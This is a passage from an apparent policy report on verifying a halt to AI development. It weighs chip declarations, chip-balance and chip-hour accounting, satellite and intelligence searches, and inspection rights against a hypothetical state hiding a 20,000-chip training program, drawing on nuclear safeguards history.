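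A method can also resemble someone else's secret without having come from it. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* discusses the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which resembled an American concept. The Soviet Union had a spy in the American program, but the design was original. A Russian weapons scientist confirmed this more than forty years later with the help of papers from a closed presidential archive. Observers would have to ask the engineer who introduced a method where it came from, and would have no such archive to check her answer against.

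### Models stronger than their recorded training

A declared model may also perform better than its recorded training seems to allow. To detect this, observers would need to know what score a given amount of computation usually produces, based on models whose training they trusted. They could then test the laboratory's models and look for any that scored far higher.

A model that performs better than its declared training compute would predict is strong evidence of a hidden program only if the gap is large. Suppose a model trained with a declared 10²³ FLOP performs as well as others trained with 10²⁴. Algorithmic progress at its historical rate would produce a tenfold gap in about two years, and one idea as good as the transformer, found by the laboratory itself, could explain most of it. The laboratory might also have used better data or accidentally trained the model on the test questions.

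Developers can also improve a weaker model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If the stronger model belonged to a hidden program, its answers might turn up in the declared laboratory as a file of unusually good training data. Observers could ask which model produced the file, have that model answer a sample of the questions again, and compare the quality of the two sets of answers. This would be the closest equivalent to comparing plutonium and waste at Yongbyon, because it checks a product against the process that supposedly made it.

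A large mismatch would show that the laboratory's account of the file was wrong, but not where the file came from. The answers might have come from human experts, or from a foreign company's model that the laboratory was using in violation of that company's terms.

A bigger weakness of capability tests is that a hidden program need not send anything back to the declared laboratory. If the host state wants a secret lead, it will keep its best model and that model's answers at the hidden site, and the declared laboratory's models will perform as observers would expect from their records. The tests are more likely to catch a state that wants to profit openly from its secret work, for instance by selling a better model and crediting it to the declared laboratory.

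### Missing money or chips

The hidden program's 20,000 chips would cost around $625 million at the 2025 price of H100s, excluding buildings and electricity. That much spending would be hard to hide in one laboratory's accounts, but much easier to hide in the defense budget of a state that owns 960,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest auditing whether an organization's cash flows add up, and asking whether its declared activities make sense for it. Their example is a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Observers would need the laboratory's budget for each project, its purchase orders and a list of its chips to make such checks. They would still find many innocent discrepancies, such as late deliveries, confidential but lawful contracts and careless bookkeeping.

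The host state could also supply the hidden cluster with chips it had reported as worn out and scrapped. If it reported 2 percent of its declared chips this way, that would be 19,200 chips, nearly enough for the cluster. Observers in the laboratory might see the order for replacements but would not see what happened to the old chips.

Observers have a better chance of noticing a hidden program when the host state alters lawful work to cover for it. Baker and colleagues include the people on such altered projects among those who might know about undeclared chips. For example, a manager might tell a robustness team to report twice as many chips as it used, to account for those diverted to the hidden program. The totals would match when an auditor at headquarters checked them, but an observer who had followed the project could ask why a routine experiment had suddenly needed so many chips.

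### What a hidden program can gain from the exempt laboratory

People and methods can also move from the exempt laboratory to the hidden program. An engineer who spends two years on permitted safety work learns to run large clusters, rescue failing training runs and get the best performance out of a model. If a halt has closed most other places where people practice these skills, the exempt laboratory might be the best place in the country for the hidden program to recruit.

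Scher and colleagues' draft forbids states from assisting or sharing prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The ban doesn't cover exempt research, which can have useful by-products. The draft restricts methods that "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for superintelligence, so methods that save less may be allowed. If a safety team found a permitted way to cut the computation in its training runs by a fifth, and a member took the method to the hidden site, the 20,000 chips there could do the work of 25,000.

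The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that leaked ideas can be less useful than they seem. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on early American work on the weapon. Holloway writes that such intelligence first prompted Soviet interest in it, but Fuchs's reports did not lead to a workable design. Soviet scientists tried without success until early 1954 to build a practical bomb from the early American concept. Fuchs had also passed on an idea that later became central to the successful American design, but neither side understood its importance in the 1940s.

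Leaks from an AI laboratory would probably be more useful than Fuchs's. His information described a design that nobody had made work, whereas a laboratory's training code already runs and a hidden team could copy it within minutes. An engineer who changed sites would also know which ideas had failed. That kind of knowledge might have saved the Soviet designers years.

Observers could reduce these leaks a little by checking network logs for large transfers of code or models, and by recording who had worked on the most useful methods and where those people went next. They could not stop anyone from remembering how a method works. A hidden program could therefore benefit from an exempt laboratory even if that laboratory had broken no rules and the observers had accurately reported that it was compliant.

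## Declarations and compute accounting

An observer in a laboratory can detect a hidden program only if it leaves some trace there. Compute accounting instead uses the records kept by most of those who made, sold and shipped the program's 20,000 chips. If the host state has to declare every AI chip it owns, the observing state can compare the declared stock with those records and ask about any difference.

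### What a declaration should contain

Baker and colleagues propose that the owners and users of large clusters each make declarations. Users would report the training code, the data, the resulting model and how busy the chips were. Owners would not strictly have to list individual chips, but a chip registry would make the declaration easier to check.

In the invented host state, an entry might cover one hall of the seventh data center. It would list the serial numbers of the hall's 80,000 chips and the cloud company that owns them. It would also record that a safety laboratory rents 10,000 of the chips, that the laboratory's largest job in March was a robustness run of 100,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and that forty named people worked on the run. Inspectors could read serial numbers in the hall, compare the owner's account with the tenant's, and ask the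 forty people what they did.

A declaration of use is more sensitive than a declaration of sites and chips. A list of sites and chips would not help a competitor much. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. A declaration of use, however, contains a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose that users report through technology that lets the other side run agreed tests on the material without reading it.

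The timing of declarations also matters. Under the usual nuclear agreement, a state sends the IAEA its first report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of each month. Some plants also make "mailbox declarations". The operator records its activities in a secure electronic mailbox almost as they happen, and inspectors may then visit at short notice. An AI laboratory could declare its large jobs this way. It would have to commit to each job's purpose before it knew whether anyone would examine the job.

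American export law already requires something like a partial declaration. Under a January 2026 rule, companies seeking a license to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must give the US government a list of the intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also describe how the recipient checks its customers. The list goes to one government and covers only new sales, but it shows that sellers can collect such information.

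A false declaration is easier to act on than silence. Suppose foreign customs officers seize a crate of AI chips bound for a warehouse in the host state. If the host has declared nothing, it can say that the chips were awaiting registration or that the agreement never covered them. If it reported those same serial numbers as scrapped in March, the crate contradicts a signed statement. The observing state can then demand an explanation of that entry without having to prove that anyone trained a prohibited model. North Korea gave inspectors a similar opportunity in 1992, when it declared a date and a quantity that their samples could contradict.

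Reporting duties could also help assign blame. Baker and colleagues reason that a cloud company or a government should normally discover a violation on its own chips or territory before a foreign inspector does. If it reports the violation, somebody else was probably responsible, and if it doesn't, it may have been complicit.

An observing state would still need to tolerate some mistakes. If clerks got one serial number in a thousand wrong, the host's registry would contain 960 false entries, nearly all of them innocent. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and escalating to focused investigations, temporary pauses of clusters and partial penalties.

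### Why chips are the thing to count

A large AI project also needs data, algorithms, people and electricity, and an agreement could in principle require accounts of any of these. Baker and colleagues compare them by how specialized each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Inspectors can audit a specialized resource without prying into unrelated business, and a bulky one is harder for a host state to hide.

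| Resource | Specialized for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |

Chips are easier to count meaningfully than algorithms and more specific to AI than electricity. An engineer can carry an algorithm out of the building on a memory stick, and copying it leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the copy. Heavy electricity use is easy to see, but steel mills and trains use electricity too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) also concludes that states can control chips more verifiably than data or algorithms because chips are physical assets.

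Chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count chips as they were produced and check that workers destroyed the defective ones.

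MIRI's *Summary* recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, many of which never train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and that a developer may be able to use many separate ones as one. A chip registry covers chips wherever their owner puts them.

### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors routinely balance their books in this way. They take the amount of material present at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". The equivalent for AI chips is

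missing chips = (opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired) − chips found

Suppose a hypothetical host state declares 960,000 chips and inspectors find all of them. If the host is honest, the production and trade records should also total 960,000. If it has hidden another 20,000 chips, accurate records would total 980,000.

For items that inspectors can count, the IAEA expects a difference of zero and investigates any other result. For powders and liquids, it expects some difference because no measurement is exact. The expected error is 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium, and 25 percent at a waste store.

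Inspectors can count the chips they find almost exactly. A host state could try some of the concealment methods the IAEA lists, such as replacing missing items with dummies or borrowing items from another site during an inspection. Serial numbers and simultaneous visits would make borrowing difficult, and random tests would expose dummies. If 20,000 of the 960,000 declared chips were dummies, inspectors who tested 200 chips at random would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

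Most of the error comes from estimating how many chips the host ought to have. Suppose the observing state's estimate of smuggled and second-hand imports has a standard error of 12,000 chips, meaning it is typically off by about that much. Suppose the standard error is 8,000 for domestic production and 4,000 for retired chips. If these errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 15,000 chips, or 1.6 percent of the stock.

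The observing state must then decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm against an honest host, it should set the alarm 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 24,700 missing chips. (This assumes that the errors follow the usual bell curve.) The alarm level is higher than the number of chips the host has hidden, so the observing state will detect the hidden program only if its errors happen to exaggerate the gap by at least 4,700 chips. The probability of that is 38 percent. In general,

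detection probability = Φ(H/σ − 1.645)

where *H* is the number of hidden chips, *σ* is the standard error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. For 50,000 hidden chips the result is 95 percent.

| Standard error | Alarm level | Chance of detecting 20,000 hidden chips | Chance of detecting 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8,200 | 99% | over 99% |
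| 10,000 | 16,400 | 64% | over 99% |
| 15,000 | 24,700 | 38% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 49,300 | 16% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 164,500 | 7% | 13% |

The balance has only a 38 percent chance of detecting a hidden program of this size, but it is still much more informative than a clean report from the observers in the laboratory. If the observing state initially puts the probability of such a program at 20 percent, a balance without an alarm lowers it to 14 percent, whereas the observers' clean report lowers it only to 19.2 percent. An alarm raises it from 20 to 65 percent, which would justify demanding explanations and further inspection, but not yet an accusation. The observing state would still have to find out where the missing chips were.

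The observing state could catch more hidden programs by tolerating more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the alarm level falls to 12,600 chips and the chance of detecting 20,000 hidden chips rises to 69 percent. But one honest host in five would then face an investigation, and states might not sign an agreement on those terms.

It would be better to reduce the error, starting with its largest source, the uncertainty about smuggled and second-hand imports. If the observing state halved that uncertainty from 12,000 chips to 6,000, the total error would fall to about 10,800 chips and the chance of detection would rise to 58 percent. Halving the uncertainty about retired chips would hardly change the result. Observers' own counts could help a little.

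A cheater who knows how the balance works can divert a number of chips small enough that the balance is likely to miss it. The IAEA lists this as "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The danger is greater at large plants, because the same percentage error covers more material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as an amount that might be enough for a bomb. At a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an earlier finding that accountancy could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. A country with 960,000 chips poses the same difficulty, since 2 percent of its stock is enough for a serious program.

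### Why later balances are more accurate

The first balance is the least accurate, because it relies on reconstructing years of purchases that nobody was tracking. Later balances can start from a stock that inspectors have counted. Suppose the host buys 200,000 chips in the following year and retires 50,000, and the observing state knows the net change to within 2,000. The observing state would then have an 80 percent chance of noticing if the host diverted as few as 5,000 chips that year.

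A host might divert 4,000 chips a year for five years, a gradual approach that the IAEA calls "protracted diversion". Each year's balance would have a 64 percent chance of raising the alarm. The IAEA also keeps a running total of the differences so that small losses add up. If the yearly errors were independent, the five-year total would show 20,000 missing chips with a standard error of about 4,500, and a test of that total would almost certainly detect the diversion.

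None of this helps with chips that the host left out of its first declaration. Repeating the original reconstruction wouldn't help much either, because analysts would use the same incomplete sales records and make the same error. They would need new evidence, such as a distributor's old accounts or a captured smuggler's ledger.

Hidden chips wear out, however, and a host that can't replace them without buying from a monitored factory will have fewer each year. Nobody seems to have good figures on how fast this happens.

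### What 20,000 chips could train

The hidden program's 20,000 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This is about seventeen times the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 and nearly twice the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024.

Algorithms have improved since then. If the computation needed for a given capability has kept falling by two-thirds each year, a run of this size at the end of 2026 could match a run of about 10²⁷ operations using mid-2024 methods. The hidden program could therefore train a model much more capable than Llama 3. It probably could not match the best models of late 2026, because leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. But if an agreement had halted everyone else, the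 program could eventually gain a lead without matching the size of those earlier projects.

### How many chips are really untracked

The standard error of 15,000 chips is an assumption, and it is probably too low for a first balance today. A member of the MIRI team that drafted the treaty has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring in the participating countries, even after a serious effort to find them. If the standard error for one country were 100,000 chips, the balance would detect 20,000 hidden chips only 7 percent of the time, barely more often than it would falsely flag an honest host.

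Some untracked chips would be in university basements, in boxes at bankrupt companies, or in gaming computers whose processors could do some AI work, so untracked chips alone would not prove that a hidden program exists. But a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would be hard to distinguish from these scattered chips.

Part of the uncertainty comes from sales made before anyone was tracking chips. Since November 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses for advanced chips sent to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, including those outside China. In May 2025 the department said it would not enforce a later, broader rule, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered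 Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were exported in the intervening year, and that data centers may keep using them.

The manufacturer and distributor presumably still have invoices for chips sold without a license, and an agreement could require them to hand these over. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because their paperwork is false. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If an observing state knew only this much about the invented host, it could not reduce its standard error to anywhere near 15,000.

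Domestic production creates a different problem, because the host state may control the factory that keeps the records. China has its own emerging supply chain for AI chips. If the hypothetical host made 200,000 chips a year and its factories reported 180,000, the 20,000 unreported chips would equip the entire hidden program. Outsiders could compare the factory's reported output with its purchases of memory and machines, many of which come from abroad, but this becomes less useful as the host learns to make them itself. Inspectors in the factory could count new chips more accurately, but they could not count chips that left before the inspectors arrived.

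Even an exact count can mislead if the chips differ in computing power. If a newer chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, a host would need to hide only 8,000 of them to match the program in the example. The registry should therefore record each chip's model, and the balance should add up computing power as well as chips.

### Computing rented abroad

A hidden program could rent its chips instead of buying them. At $2 an hour per H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, renting 20,000 of them for 100 days would cost $96 million, compared with roughly $625 million to buy them. If the chips were in another country, they would count toward that country's stock, and the host state's chip balance would show nothing missing.

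The United States has recently tried to restrict this kind of renting. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Citing the risk of diversion, it also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain customers with American parent companies. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

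The rule may reveal more about who rents what, because companies will have to apply for licenses. It does not measure how much computing Chinese companies were renting before, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the computing involved. How much the rule reveals will also depend on what counts as "significant", since a company that rented small amounts from twenty providers might stay below the limit at each.

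An agreement could cover rented computing by having both the provider and the customer declare it, then comparing their reports. The IAEA does this with nuclear material that crosses borders, matching what one state says it shipped with what another says it received. The method works only if the country with the data center takes part. A customer could also rent through a shell company, so that the provider accurately reports the rental but names the wrong user. Checking who really owns large customers would therefore matter as much as counting chips.

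### Accounting for chip-hours

The host state could also do prohibited work on chips it has declared. To rule this out, inspectors need a second balance, which compares the chip-hours available on known clusters with the chip-hours that declared jobs account for. The host's 960,000 chips provide 2.3 billion chip-hours in 100 days. The hidden program would use 48 million of them, about 2 percent.

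A safety research exemption makes this second balance necessary, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. An agreement that only limited how many chips each state owned would not need it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how the check could work. Each data center would keep a register of what its chips have done. A verifier would confirm some of the entries, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The operator would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

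To find out how many hours the chips were busy, Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the servers, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. It is harder to know how many hours a declared job should have taken. Their simplest method is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose the safety laboratory declares a robustness run of 1.44 × 10²³ operations on H100-class chips. At 40 percent utilization the run takes 100,000 chip-hours, and at 50 percent it takes 80,000.

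If the verifier assumes 40 percent utilization but the laboratory secretly achieves 50, the laboratory can finish the run early, use the other 20,000 chip-hours for prohibited work, and still submit accounts that add up. If the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest laboratory manages only 40, 20,000 chip-hours of legitimate work will look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed figure high, to leave cheaters no slack, and then help honest laboratories reach it. That help would transfer technology to a rival, but they think the possible gains are limited because training runs commonly reach about 50 percent already. Across all kinds of jobs, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

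Verifiers could instead use power consumption to estimate how many operations the chips performed. But the energy used per operation depends on the kind of job, the cooling and the age of the chips. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. That variation is almost as large as the 2 percent of chip-hours the observing state is looking for. A job's pattern of power use over time may reveal more than the total, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying jobs this way will be difficult if a determined state is trying to disguise them, though temporary access to the code would help.

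Running a job again is more direct, but the results may not match exactly even when the host is honest. Chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles to repeating a model's answers exactly and offer a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers that the software used. The laboratory would also have to keep its data for later checks. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a model's everyday use would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it.

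A host could also accept physical limits that make some violations impractical. Large training runs require chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a finished model requires much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run finished models that answer in text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. These limits would suit clusters declared for everyday AI use, but not the exempt laboratory's own cluster if its safety work includes large training runs.

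Inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately if states let them in. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet reliably verify rules on what data centers compute, but that this should be possible after five years of serious effort. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cruder checks, such as confirming that idle chips draw almost no power.

### When a few chips are enough

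Accounting works best when a violation takes many chips, but algorithmic progress is reducing the number needed. At the historical rate, work that takes 20,000 chips now would take about 2,200 in two years and about 740 in three. With a standard error of 15,000 chips, the chip balance would have a 7 percent chance of detecting 2,200 missing chips, barely above the false-alarm rate. The observing state would have to reduce its error about ninefold in two years to keep its current 38 percent chance of detection.

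Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement cannot forever prevent violations of a fixed size. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced AI and gain time to prepare defenses before others can build AI that is equally advanced. Limits on making new chips, and perhaps on large experiments with new algorithms, could gain some more time. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals assuming that algorithms may improve rapidly.

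Small experiments are already undetectable with either balance. Many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed so few chips that a secret team could have developed them without any chips missing from the accounts.

A registry that exempts small owners would let a host hide training by spreading it across many small sites. With a complete registry, scattering the chips wouldn't help, because inspectors would count them as missing wherever they were. But if anyone could keep up to 100 chips without declaring them, a host could place 20,000 with 200 apparently independent companies and connect them over the internet. Harack and colleagues assume that training across scattered chips will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centers as well as large ones. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would force the host to use at least 1,250 owners for the same 20,000 chips.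 It would also bring many more universities and businesses under inspection, and their honest mistakes would add to the error in the balance.

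## Searching for undeclared sites

A chip balance can show that 20,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. To find them, the observing state has to study the country from outside, narrow the search to a few suspect buildings, and then get someone inside.

### What satellites can pick out

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group catalogs AI data centers, mostly from public sources. Its analysts look for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. They can also estimate a site's power use from the number and size of the fans, and think their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five.

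Cooling equipment, generators and a substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which may be just as big but has only trucks and loading bays around it. They are less useful for distinguishing an AI data center from an ordinary one, which also needs them.

Smaller sites are harder to identify from above. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably reveal undisguised data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. Such a data center could fit into 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and can use the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure is only a rough guide, because it is based on one small test in which software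 recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it.

The hidden program in the invented host state would draw about 20 megawatts. If the host had not disguised the site, an analyst looking at the right image would probably recognize a data center, but would first need a reason to look there. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, finds that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch. Epoch AI's searches usually start from a hint. After press reports placed Amazon data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

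Photographs are more useful for exposing false statements about known sites than for finding undeclared ones. In April 2025, a company building a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete, but FAS found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data center belonging to the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15.

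In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about infrared images, because heat is difficult to mask. Infrared also shows whether a site is running. SatVu, which sells such images, claims a resolution of 3.5 meters by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. But blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares, which SatVu also hopes to monitor, give off heat too, so a hot site is not necessarily a data center.

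### Electricity and purchase records

Most businesses use much less electricity at night, whereas a training cluster runs around the clock. An observing state with access to a utility's records could look for large, steady loads, but smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have them too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in its own country, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, almost four times what the hidden program would need. A host state that was cheating could also stop the utility from handing over its records, whereas observing by satellite doesn't require anyone's permission.

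Very large sites also need power lines that are visible from space. Scher and colleagues say a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses an amount of electricity comparable to a small city's. The hidden program would use about as much as 20,000 American homes, and an existing industrial connection might already supply that much.

Purchases and other records can also reveal data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers about the many specialized components that data centers need besides chips. Epoch AI uses tax agreements, air-quality permits for diesel generators, and statements by builders and grid operators. Wasil and colleagues suggest also checking customs data, because it would be suspicious if a region imported far more AI chips than its declared sites need.

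Much of this equipment goes to data centers that do no AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that work other than AI accounts for more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity use. Secrecy is not a sign of cheating either. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes ordinary American projects that hide behind obscure holding companies for as long as possible, including a Meta project under the name Wildcat LLC.

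The industry's growth in 2025 and 2026 has made the largest sites easier to find. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. But the catalog favors large sites, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity. A 20-megawatt site that would once have attracted attention is now small, and it can blend in with far more building sites and generator orders.

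If an agreement halted the expansion of AI, new construction would become more conspicuous again. That would help detect a program that started building after the agreement, but not one that had finished by then. Rising power density should help detect both, because Epoch AI expects that running a modern AI data center without obvious outdoor cooling will become harder.

### National intelligence

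*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in the early 1970s, they checked each other from a distance, using satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. They were mostly counting missiles, which are easier to recognize from above than the contents of a data center.

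Intelligence agencies can also recruit insiders, intercept messages and follow payments. Baker and colleagues therefore count national intelligence as a full layer of verification that could in principle reveal any kind of violation. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, which a capable state could evade. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. They would leave spying to states, since an international agency with its own spies would be a new danger to its members. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on a stronger state that had its own reasons to watch the host.

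The agencies' main difficulty would be telling a hidden program from a lawful secret one. A classified military data center also has guards, vetted staff and unexplained deliveries. Agencies can also be badly wrong. In 2003 the American and British governments insisted that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. An observing state may also be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source, and the host can then say the accusation was made up.

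The IAEA protects itself partly by checking other states' tips against its own information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes software that gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts for the agency twice a day. Analysts then discard what is irrelevant. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, because they would not need any government's consent. It would be incomplete, but it could give a satellite analyst the kind of hint that led Epoch AI to Madison County.

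### Whether to look for buildings or follow chips

Researchers disagree about how much a direct search can achieve. Wasil and colleagues think states could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure with satellites, energy data, and customs and financial records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic, arguing that a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. It adds that states might refuse inspections of some data centers because they run classified government networks. It proposes monitoring data centers, but relies more on tracking chips from the factory.

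The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, would combine the two. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of them in enormous data centers and the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. If the invented host state has 980,000 chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 14,700 chips, nearly three-quarters of what the hidden program needs.

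The project is also not confident in its numbers. Its post *additional research for plan a* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects. A commenter there quotes the project's estimate that China, with a year to prepare, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reply to another comment says that the median figure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, does not yet account for the chance of detecting the covert project afterwards.

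Much of the disagreement depends on when the chips were made. New chips come from a few factories where inspectors can count them, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is tracked, inspectors need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Older chips are harder to trace, and Epoch AI could link only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in one public dataset to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the others but still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. An observing state would therefore need to search for the building as well as the paperwork to find a cluster that the host state assembled before signing.

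### Computing leaves no dust

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes detect work that ended years ago, as they did with the swabs from North Korea's glove boxes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists such environmental sampling among the methods that can reveal undeclared activity. Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

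Training a model leaves no residue that inspectors could test for. The heat soon disperses, and swabbing a chip could not show whether the chip had been used to train a prohibited model or render a film. The remaining evidence is mostly records, such as electricity bills, invoices and saved files, all of which the host state may control.

Old satellite photographs are the nearest substitute, because the host cannot alter pictures that others took. Analysts can use them to see when a building went up. FAS notes that images taken during construction can also show the foundations, from which analysts might estimate how many rows of equipment the finished hall would hold. However, the photographs would not show when computing took place inside the building.

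Outsiders might also detect a hidden model through its effects, such as a sudden run of scientific or military advances. Baker and colleagues caution that these effects might appear only after the model had done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. If the owner used the model only internally, for instance to speed up its own AI research, outsiders might notice nothing for a long time.

Inspectors who reach an AI site after the chips have been removed would find an empty hall with an unusually large power supply, whereas nuclear inspectors who arrive a year late may still find evidence.

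### The right to visit a suspect building

Suppose again that the hidden program occupies one of the 200 buildings in the invented host state with enough power for it. Satellite analysts have a 70 percent chance of flagging the right building, but they also flag 10 percent of the innocent ones. Analysts of purchase records have a 60 percent chance of flagging the right building and also flag 10 percent of the innocent ones. If the two teams' errors are independent, both teams will flag about two innocent buildings, and there is a 42 percent chance that both will flag the real site. Even if the program certainly exists, a building that both teams flag is the right one only about one time in six.

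That is far too weak for an accusation, but it is a good reason to visit. Once an inspector is inside, "it will be immediately clear that it is a data center", as Scher and colleagues put it, and the inspector could then check for AI chips. This is much easier than determining whether a declared laboratory's experiment really serves safety.

With seven visits a year, inspectors could go first to the buildings that both teams flagged, then use the remaining visits on those that only the satellite analysts flagged. This would give them about a 49 percent chance of finding the program, compared with 3.5 percent if they chose seven buildings at random. Careful concealment would lower these odds, probably by making the right building harder for both teams to flag. If it halved each team's chance of flagging that building, the inspectors' chance of finding the program would fall to about 17 percent.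 Without a right to visit, the observing state would have only a list of suspicious buildings.

Existing treaties provide three kinds of access that an AI agreement could copy.

| Kind of access | What it allows | How often inspectors have used it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | Access beyond routine inspections when the state's information is inadequate | Once in Romania in 1992, at the government's invitation; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
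| Access under the Additional Protocol | Visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some buildings on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Routinely, on the order of a hundred times a year |
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse | Never in the convention's first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022 |

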